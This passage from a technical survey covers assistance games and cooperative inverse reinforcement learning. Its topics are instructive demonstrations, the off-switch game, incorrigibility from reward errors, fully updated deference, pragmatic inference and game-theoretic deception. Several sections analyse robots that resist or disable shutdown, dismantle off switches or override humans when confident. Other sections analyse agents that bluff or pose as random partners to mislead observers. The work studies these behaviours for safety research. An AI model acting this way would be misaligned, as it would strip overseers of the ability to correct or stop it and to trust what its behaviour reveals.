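Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. As an expert demonstrator, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and acts as if it were 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples, which are actually worth $0.51 \times 90 = 45.9$ to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

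| The human makes | Worth of her items | The robot makes | Worth of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. For any $\theta$, making two staples gives a total of $92(1-\theta)$, making one of each gives 51, and making two paperclips gives $92\theta$. One of each is best when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert demonstrator would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

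The robot's replies remain optimal after this change. If it knows her plan and sees one of each, it infers that $\theta$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Since neither player can gain by changing policy alone, their policies form an equilibrium. A robot that assumed she was an expert demonstrator would do the same here, though it would wrongly conclude that $\theta$ was exactly 0.5. In other games, a robot can gain by interpreting the human's actions as chosen to inform it, which is called pragmatic inference.

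In this example, teaching raises the human and robot's average reward across all values of $\theta$ only slightly, from 69 with expert demonstrations to about 69.3. Too much teaching can do harm. If the human made one of each whenever $\theta$ was between one third and two thirds, the average would fall to 68.1, because people with fairly clear preferences would get a mixture they did not want. The example still proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot that expects them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave differently from what the robot's algorithm assumes.

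### Teaching a robot where to go

They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. In the second half, the robot starts from a random place and moves by itself. The reward at each place is a weighted sum of features, each of which is strongest near one point on the map. The robot does not know the weights and estimates them from the demonstration by maximum-entropy IRL.

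In one example, the map has two areas with high reward. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond that area's location. An instructive demonstrator visits both, so the robot's estimate of rewards across the whole map is much more accurate.

Computing the best demonstration exactly would be too slow. The simulated teacher instead chose the route $\tau$ that maximised

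$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the route and $\phi_\theta$ is the total that the robot would expect from someone with reward parameter $\theta$. The first term is the reward that the teacher collects. The second is a penalty for showing the robot feature totals that would suggest other values of $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much that matters.

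The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights and tried both kinds of demonstration with each, on maps with 3 features and with 10. They measured how much reward the robot lost through its errors about $\theta$, how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the routes implied by the two differed. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures on both types of map. On the second and third measures, the advantage was greater with 3 features, which they took to suggest that fewer unknown weights are easier to teach.

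The result depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the route. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions led to the same best route, so the teacher could not distinguish them. The robot lost least when it expected a moderate number of mistakes. This fits the earlier result that occasional mistakes reveal more about rewards than perfect choices do.

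This experiment used a simulated teacher, not people. The teacher was given the exact value of $\theta$ and the algorithm the robot used. The main measure counted only what the robot earned afterwards, not what the teacher gave up during the demonstration. The experiment is good evidence that better demonstrations exist, but it did not test whether people would find them.

### Agreeing on a plan and on a prior

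The main objection to using optimal pairs as a guide for real robots is that nobody can program the human. Suppose the human in the office can clap or whistle before the robot starts work, without losing any reward. Clapping for paperclips and whistling for staples is an optimal plan, and so is the reverse. If $\theta$ is 0.9 and she follows the first plan while the robot follows the second, she claps and the robot makes 90 staples. These are worth 9 to her, whereas 90 paperclips would be worth 81. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the objection, calling it infeasible to make both players follow a fixed plan. They leave the question of how independent players come to coordinate to later work.

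The robot's prior must also include the true value of $\theta$. If the robot is certain that $\theta$ is below 0.4 and allows for human error, it will attribute any number of paperclips the human makes to error and continue to make staples. This violates the grain of truth condition, applied here to values instead of strategies. The theorem about the robot's belief still holds, but the belief is then a sufficient statistic for a game that excludes the true $\theta$.

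Both assumptions are easier to accept for a tool with a narrow purpose. A designer can list the dishes that a kitchen robot's owner might want, and owners can learn how the robot interprets their gestures. Such a list is much harder to write for a system that may affect anything a person cares about. Researchers have long disputed whether the model works for systems like that, and have mostly debated whether a robot that is uncertain about its objective would let people switch it off.

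### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective changes this. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the human, and only the human knows $U$. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the setting in Harsanyi's terms, with chance drawing $U$ from a distribution that both players know.

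The robot can gain by waiting only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

A rational human allows the plan only when $U$ is positive. Waiting then gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, so $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could have either sign. The switch is useful to the robot because the human's decision to use it carries information about $U$. A lightning strike could also turn the robot off, but it is equally likely whether the plan is good or bad, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

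The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −50, and the human is equally likely to make the wrong decision in either case.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
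| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain it knows best will override anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also derived the incentive for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

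$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the plan's worth, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, and more confidence in either direction favours acting on the guess. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables the switch. With a human of limited rationality, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

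In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at picking a plan to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

### Errors that the robot does not know about

These results assume that the robot's belief is right given its evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In its example, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, so she wants the risky action only if $\theta$ is 0. With 10% probability, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that sets the risky action's value to $2 + 52\theta$.

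The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but learning more about $\theta$ would no longer change its choice, because it values the risky action at 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50. Even if she gives the best possible orders, her average result is −1.05. An off switch makes no difference, because the robot treats the order to shut down as more evidence about $\theta$ and carries on.

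Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The human can always ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which earns her 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the switch if it can still reach its goal. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down unnecessarily. A reward that exactly matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch has some downside for the robot. If dismantling the switch brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts, the robot will dismantle it.

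Testing the robot's model against human behaviour first does not catch every error either. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts perfectly that the human will take "the action", passes the test, and then performs the bad one every time. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, and thinks such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL.

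Later work specifies what is needed to guarantee that an agent accepts correction. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will never keep running when a vigilant human would have asked it to stop if, among other conditions, the robot knows everything the human has observed and the human never asks for shutdown needlessly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet a standard list of five requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class that allows the agent to tamper with its own rewards. The paper instead ranks several reward functions, so that those for safety restrict the agent's choices before it considers the task.

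### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even if the code contains no mistakes. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three possible utility functions and begins to act on one of them. When it sees its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that this function is wrong. The other two are now equally likely, and people know which is right. If the best compromise between the two would be worth 40, while people left to themselves would achieve 60, the AI should let them switch it off.

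But the robot may also be able to avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If it expects this to be worth 90, it will resist. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, and note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

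Defenders of assistance games reply that if the AI is right about the 90, people are better off when it stays on. Resistance is harmful only if the AI is mistaken about what they want, and in that case the fault lies with its prior or its model of human behaviour. Arbital largely accepts this. If someone could write down a prior that reliably led to people's true values, the AI would not need to defer. Its objection is that nobody knows how to write such a prior, and deference was supposed to protect people when the prior is wrong.

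*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would accept correction about it, but it is certain about the paperclips. Giving it uncertainty that no evidence could resolve, such as the ambiguity between a reward function and its opposite, would not help either. Arbital points out that the AI would then average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

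Both sides can therefore accept the theorems. A robot defers for as long as it expects to get information from the human's decision that it can't get more easily another way. How long it defers depends on how fast it learns and how reliable it thinks people are, and whether the outcome is good depends on what its prior left out. The case for CIRL is stronger when people can still correct the prior between versions than when a system has only one chance to be right.

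Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's inventors, has recently emphasised the limits of alignment. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports an October 2026 interview with him, shortly after OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

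In the interview, Russell mainly criticises the practice of giving a powerful system a fixed objective in advance. CIRL was designed to avoid that practice, so he is not retracting the idea. But his comments are in some tension with the hope at the end of the 2016 paper for machines that provably converge to the right purpose. He now also wants governments to require certification before a model's release, as they do for passenger aircraft. This safeguard would not depend on the machine's own uncertainty.

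## Learning from actions chosen to inform

In the office-supplies example, a person who slightly prefers staples does best by making one staple and one paperclip, because of what the robot will conclude from this. An action is pedagogic if someone chooses it partly for what it teaches the observer. A pragmatic observer assumes the person chooses actions this way, while a literal observer assumes the person is thinking only about the task.

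People act differently when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had 59 people move through a grid to one of three goals. They promised some participants a bonus for reaching the goal, and others a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer before the participant arrived. Participants with a partner took that route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest, even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

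In a second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it to someone detoured over several safe colours and looped between them. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching, learned the rewards better from these detours than from the efficient routes.

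### A likelihood that depends on the observer's belief

For a literal observer, the probability of an action given $\theta$ is the same whatever the observer currently believes. This cannot be right for a person who is teaching, because they have no reason to demonstrate what the robot already understands. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore put the robot's belief $b$ into the likelihood:

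$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,\,b,\,a^H,\,a^R;\,\theta)} \qquad\quad b'(\theta) \propto P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward the pair can expect after the human does $a^H$ and the robot does $a^R$. The human teaches the robot only as far as a better-informed robot will do more for her, because informing it earns her no reward in itself.

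The two formulas are circular because an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, and how the robot should interpret it depends on which actions are worth taking. Fisac and colleagues solve for probabilities that satisfy both formulas at once, working backwards from the last step. There may be several solutions, as with clapping and whistling in the office.

The robot can still discard its history once it has computed $b$. But it can no longer treat each action as a fixed amount of evidence, as it could in Bayesian IRL, because the strength of that evidence may depend on the current belief. The order of the actions can therefore matter.

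In one example, a person wants soup and the robot wrongly expects salad. On her second turn, the person does nothing. A literal robot goes on to make salad, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup.

With four recipes and a robot that starts undecided, the calculated success rates were as follows.

| Human's rationality | Human ignores the robot's inferences, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
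|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the columns, so these figures do not show how a pragmatic robot would do with a person who isn't teaching.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace the circular problem with a chain of four models:

1. A solitary human acts as if the robot did not exist.
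2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching the solitary human.
3. A pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot would respond to each of her actions, and picks the action with the best joint result.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching the pedagogic human.

This is level-$k$ reasoning with the solitary human at the lowest level. In their block-building task, the human and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

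Let $b$ be the robot's prior probability that the person wants the wide shape. A perfectly rational solitary human who wants it always places her block at the side. If she wants the L, either position is a good start, so she picks the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

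This is an inference ceiling, because no other action by the human would be better evidence for the wide shape. If $b$ is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.33, so the robot still thinks the L more likely and completes it by putting the last block on top. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and completes it by adding a block at the side. The robot completes the L either way whenever $b$ is below one third. Greater rationality would not help her, since the formula already assumes that she is perfectly rational.

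If the literal robot always chose its best reply, a pedagogic human would have no reason to prefer either position, because both would lead to the L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have her reason about a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and that $b = 0.2$. It would then answer a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. Her two options are then worth the following:

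| The human places her block | Worth to her if she wants the wide shape | Worth to her if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She now has a definite best action for each goal, which is to place the block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the L. A pragmatic robot that expects a perfectly rational person to act this way is certain of her goal after one block and builds the right shape.

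The pragmatic robot is no longer certain if the human is less rational. After a side block, its belief in the wide shape is 0.95 if the human's $\beta$ is 10, 0.71 if it is 5, and only 0.31 if it is 1, in which case the robot again builds the L. A side block is also weaker evidence when the imagined literal robot makes fewer mistakes. If that robot's $\beta$ were 10 instead of 1, the human's options would differ in value by only about 0.0025, and her $\beta$ would have to be about 1,700 for the pragmatic robot's belief to reach 0.95.

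People might not need to notice such small differences if they learned what each action means. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. In this task, the same code is best at every value of $b$, so the person doesn't need to know what the robot currently believes.

### How far the theorem reaches

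Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the last two models in the chain form an optimal pair for the whole game under three conditions. Every goal must have signalling actions that are not among the pedagogic human's best actions for any other goal. The pair must be able to signal and still earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Both players must also approach perfect rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also give a quick procedure that checks the first two conditions and returns the code. Its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

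Few tasks meet these conditions. There can be no more goals than the human has actions, so the block-building example would fail with a third shape. The first move in that task also fails, because every first block is the same. The office example fails because someone who slightly prefers staples gives up 0.02 to teach by making one of each, and because $\theta$ has infinitely many values. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation on the block-building task and did not test them with people.

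### Solving larger games

In the POMDP version of a CIRL game, the coordinator may have to choose among a huge number of rules for the human at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed the need to search through them.

Their method plans backwards from the last step. When it evaluates a robot plan $\sigma$, it already has the robot's later response to each human action. The human knows $\theta$, so the method can work out what each of her actions is worth to her and how likely she is to choose it. If the plan begins with $a^R$ and continues as $\sigma(a^H)$ after the human does $a^H$, its value is

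$$V_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s,\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} P(a^H \mid s,\theta,\sigma) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s',\theta)$$

The search now covers only the robot's own actions. The human may be perfectly rational, Boltzmann-rational or anything else, as long as her choices depend on the values of her actions.

In a cooking game with three recipes and two ingredients, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

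Some of the solutions contain actions that make sense only as signals. In one game, a person wants either tomato soup or a sandwich. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Adding bread would help make the sandwich, but the soup also contains bread, so the robot might not be able to tell which she wants.

Malik and colleagues also tested their robots with simulated people who did not teach. In a game with four recipes, the robot and human made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as though the robot were not learning, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and 40% if she was not.

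All these calculations assume that the human knows what the robot believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the human instead estimates the robot's belief with a particle filter. Each of the 100 particles is a complete belief that the robot might hold, and the filter weights each one by how well it explains the robot's actions.

The experiments used only simulated humans. The human's estimate of the robot's belief came to match the actual belief after about 260 steps with $\beta = 1$, 140 with $\beta = 5$ and 80 with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 0.5$ she acted too randomly for the two to match. However, the robot ended up less confident of her true preference at $\beta = 10$ than at $\beta = 5$. The human can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about what she wants. Another limitation is that the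 robot interprets her actions as if her estimate of its belief were already correct.

### AssistanceZero

A game with $10^{400}$ possible house plans is far too large for methods that consider each value of $\theta$ in turn. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting assistant learned to build almost nothing, because a block placed without knowing the plan is usually wrong. Even after extensive adjustments, the assistant contributed only about 7% of a house.

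AssistanceZero separates inferring the person's building plan from choosing the assistant's actions. A neural network takes the history as input and predicts which of ten block types belongs at each of the 1,100 locations, along with the person's next action. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose the assistant's next action.

The network's belief about the plan thus consists of 11,000 probabilities instead of $10^{400}$. On its own, such a list cannot represent how blocks depend on each other, for example that a wall has the same height throughout, either four or five blocks. This limitation matters less because each block earns its reward separately, and because the network revises all its predictions after the person's next action. Through these revisions, one broken block could change what the assistant expected of a whole wall.

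AssistanceZero contributed 27% of the house when working with a simulated builder, and reduced the builder's own block placements and removals from 200 to 158. In a separate test, removing the network's memory cut the assistant's contribution from 25.2% to −0.6%, meaning that it slightly hindered the build overall. The memoryless version could still see who had last changed each block, but this did little to make up for the missing history.

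The assistant also depends on the human model it trains with. Two models that simply pursued reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues instead combined planning with imitation of five people, whom they recorded building alone and with a human helper. This model completed 26%. The assistant learns to respond to the model's behaviour, so it needs no theory of how people teach, but it can learn to recognise only the kinds of teaching that the model reproduces.

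The study with human players had 16 participants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

### Working out a code over many rounds

A person and an assistant who have not agreed on what the person's actions mean may still work it out by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in a repeated game where the person's preference can change every round. The person sees the preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action before it replies, and then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in a CIRL game, the assistant sees the reward.

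They measure success by *assistance regret*. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first term is a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. One rule turns preferences into human actions, and the other turns human actions into replies. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 31 billion such pairs.

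Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The person changes her rule only occasionally, which gives the assistant time to learn it by trial and error. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing each change, the rate improves to $T^{1/2}$, the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is smaller by a factor of 10 without the code and 100 with it.

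They also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for any larger $\alpha$ unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This limit applies to the hardest games, and a pair can do much better than 63% in an easy one such as block-building.

The guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, which few people would do. They also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as a person's wishes might after an assistant's mistake. It is still unknown whether the faster rate is possible without a prior agreement, or whether the results extend to a single preference that lasts for many steps.

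### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can go wrong by treating an action as a deliberate signal when it was not meant as one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It sees a person take the pavement, but she may be avoiding the grass or may have picked one of two equally good routes. The pragmatic robot concludes that grass is forbidden, because if it were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show this.

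Milli and Dragan prove that misjudging the person is worse in this direction than in the other. Whatever the shared task, a literal robot with a person who teaches does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't. The proof has three steps:

- A teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who isn't teaching, since otherwise she would not change her behaviour.
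- With a person who isn't teaching, no robot can do better than the literal one, which is designed for her.
- The teacher with the literal robot therefore does at least as well as the other person with the pragmatic robot.

The block-building task fits this pattern. The next table gives the average reward when the wide shape has a prior probability of 0.2 and everyone is perfectly rational.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
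|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Person who does not | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal robot always builds the L, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot always builds the shape a teacher wants. But when people aren't teaching, half of those who want the L place their first block at the side, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly builds the wide shape.

The better choice of robot here depends on how many people teach. If a fraction $q$ do, a robot that takes this into account believes in the wide shape, after a side block, with probability

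$$\frac{2b}{2b + (1-q)(1-b)}$$

This equals the literal robot's ceiling when $q = 0$ and equals 1 when $q = 1$. When $b = 0.2$, it exceeds one half if more than half of people teach. When $b = 0.05$, it exceeds one half only if more than about 89% of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each robot had to pick the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both learned from people who were teaching, though this difference was not significant.

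One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, and the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the others. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot was still right 90% of the time and more accurate than the literal one. Real teaching must therefore differ from the model in other ways too. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but using it did not improve the robot's guesses about their rewards.

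One model can predict actions better than another and still infer values worse. The proof uses a small invented data set in which the better predictor infers values worse only because the robot's prior is wrong, but the point doesn't depend on a wrong prior. A model might gain accuracy by predicting which way round people loop over the tiles, which is no evidence of which colours are safe, and still misjudge the detours that are evidence of it.

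Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control over the result, even if its model of her is inaccurate. The block-building example supports this. When $b$ is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it from the literal robot, whatever she does. With the pragmatic robot, a person who wants the L can always get it by placing her first block on top, at no disadvantage to her, so users can learn to avoid this robot's mistakes.

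This argument is about what people could achieve, while Milli and Dragan measured what robots inferred from people's actual behaviour. Their participants demonstrated a task for someone who would see it later, so they had no chance to notice a misunderstanding and adapt. For first-time users in that position, the evidence favours a literal robot. The case for a pragmatic robot is stronger when a person works with it every day, sees how it responds and can signal each goal without losing reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether such people learn the signals. When signalling reduces reward or goals outnumber actions, a person may have no easy way to correct a pragmatic robot that has become certain too soon.

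## Agents that try to shape what is inferred

A person teaching a robot changes her behaviour to help the robot understand what she wants. A buyer may instead hide how much he wants something, because a seller who finds out can charge him more for it.

A seller who repeatedly offers the same product to one buyer, and knows that it is worth between 0 and 100 to the buyer, might search for the exact value by halving the range. The first price is 50, and the next is 75 if the buyer accepts or 25 if the buyer refuses. If the product is worth 100 to the buyer, accepting every offer yields gains of 50, 25 and 12.5 in the first three rounds, as the price climbs towards 100. If the buyer instead refuses the first offer and accepts the rest, the gains are 0, 75 and 62.5, and the price stays below 50 from then on. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) calls refusing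 a price below the buyer's value a lie.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes learning to mislead an observer as the dual problem of IRL. It distinguishes hiding a goal from signalling a false one. Signalling a false goal often sacrifices more reward at first, but its effects are stronger and last longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives an example of hiding, in which a radar sacrifices a little performance so that its behaviour only just passes an adversary's test for whether it is maximising any utility function. This makes it harder for the adversary to infer the radar's utility function, and so to jam the radar.

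### Taking the wrong fruit

In some models, deception is part of the agent's goal. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the agent's reward depends directly on what the observer believes about the agent's true reward function. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows that deception can also arise between agents that care only about ordinary payoffs.

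In their game, a buyer stands between an apple and an orange. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, and so do their distances. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance. The seller sees the choice and the distances but not the values, and sets a price for each fruit so that the two prices also add up to 10. The buyer then buys one, gaining its value minus the price, and the seller earns the price.

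| Level | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Naive buyer | Takes the better fruit each time and ignores the seller |
| 0 | Trusting seller | Uses Bayesian IRL, assuming a naive buyer |
| 1 | Bluffing buyer | Chooses the first fruit partly to get a lower price later |
| 2 | Sceptical seller | Interprets the first choice as a possible bluff |
| 3 | Cornered buyer | Plans around the scepticism but has little room to do so |

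A naive buyer normally walks to an apple 8 steps away only if they value it at more than 8. The trusting seller therefore prices it just under 8 and is almost sure to sell it.

The bluffing buyer foresees this. For example, the apple might be 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. If we ignore random errors, the buyer's options have the following outcomes.

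| First fruit | Gain from it | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | About 9 | About 0.5 | About 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | About 5 | About 4.5 | About 4 |

Walking to the orange would show the seller that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer. By taking the unwanted apple instead, the buyer loses a little now but later gets the orange for much less. Milder bluffs also help the buyer. When the apple is 7 steps away, the bluffing buyer becomes more likely than not to take it only once it is worth about 7.5, which lowers the later price.

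Alon and colleagues use the mutual information between a buyer's choice and preferences to measure how much an observer learns about the preferences from the choice, on average. With the apple 1 step away and no random errors, a naive buyer's choice carries 0.47 bits. The bluffing buyer takes the apple whatever it is worth, so its choice carries no information about its preferences.

The sceptical seller therefore ignores the choice at such short distances and prices the fruits equally. As the apple gets further away, bluffing requires a longer walk, and the seller raises the apple's price, though by less than the extra distance. If the buyer walks to the further fruit, the seller treats this as very strong evidence that the buyer likes it, since a bluffer would have taken the nearer one. A buyer who anticipates this can deceive the seller only slightly, mainly when the fruits are about equally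 far away.

The buyers deceive because they hold nested beliefs and their interests conflict with the seller's. These results come from simulations of a single encounter, in which each agent assumes the other reasons exactly one level below it.

### Posing as a random partner

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent can protect itself from a partner who reasons more deeply than it does. In their main game, a sender receives 1 unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

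The simplest senders do not model the receiver. Some make random offers. Others want to keep at least 0.1 or 0.5. They start with offers near zero and raise them only after a refusal. A receiver that knows these types refuses low offers from the second group until the offers stop improving. It accepts anything from a random sender, because refusing would not change the next offer.

A sender who models this receiver can exploit it by pretending to make random offers. The sender opens with a fairly high offer, which a sender who starts near zero is very unlikely to make, and then drops to very low ones. On average, it kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it insisted on keeping.

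The receiver does not detect the trick by applying Bayes' rule, because the update only compares its hypotheses with one another, and the true one is not among them. A random sender choosing from the 11 possible offers is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times as to produce any other sequence of twelve offers.

A deceiver can make the same mistake. In a second game, chance selects one of two payoff tables at the start. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown in that cell. The column player never knows which table was selected, and neither player sees any winnings until the end.

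| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

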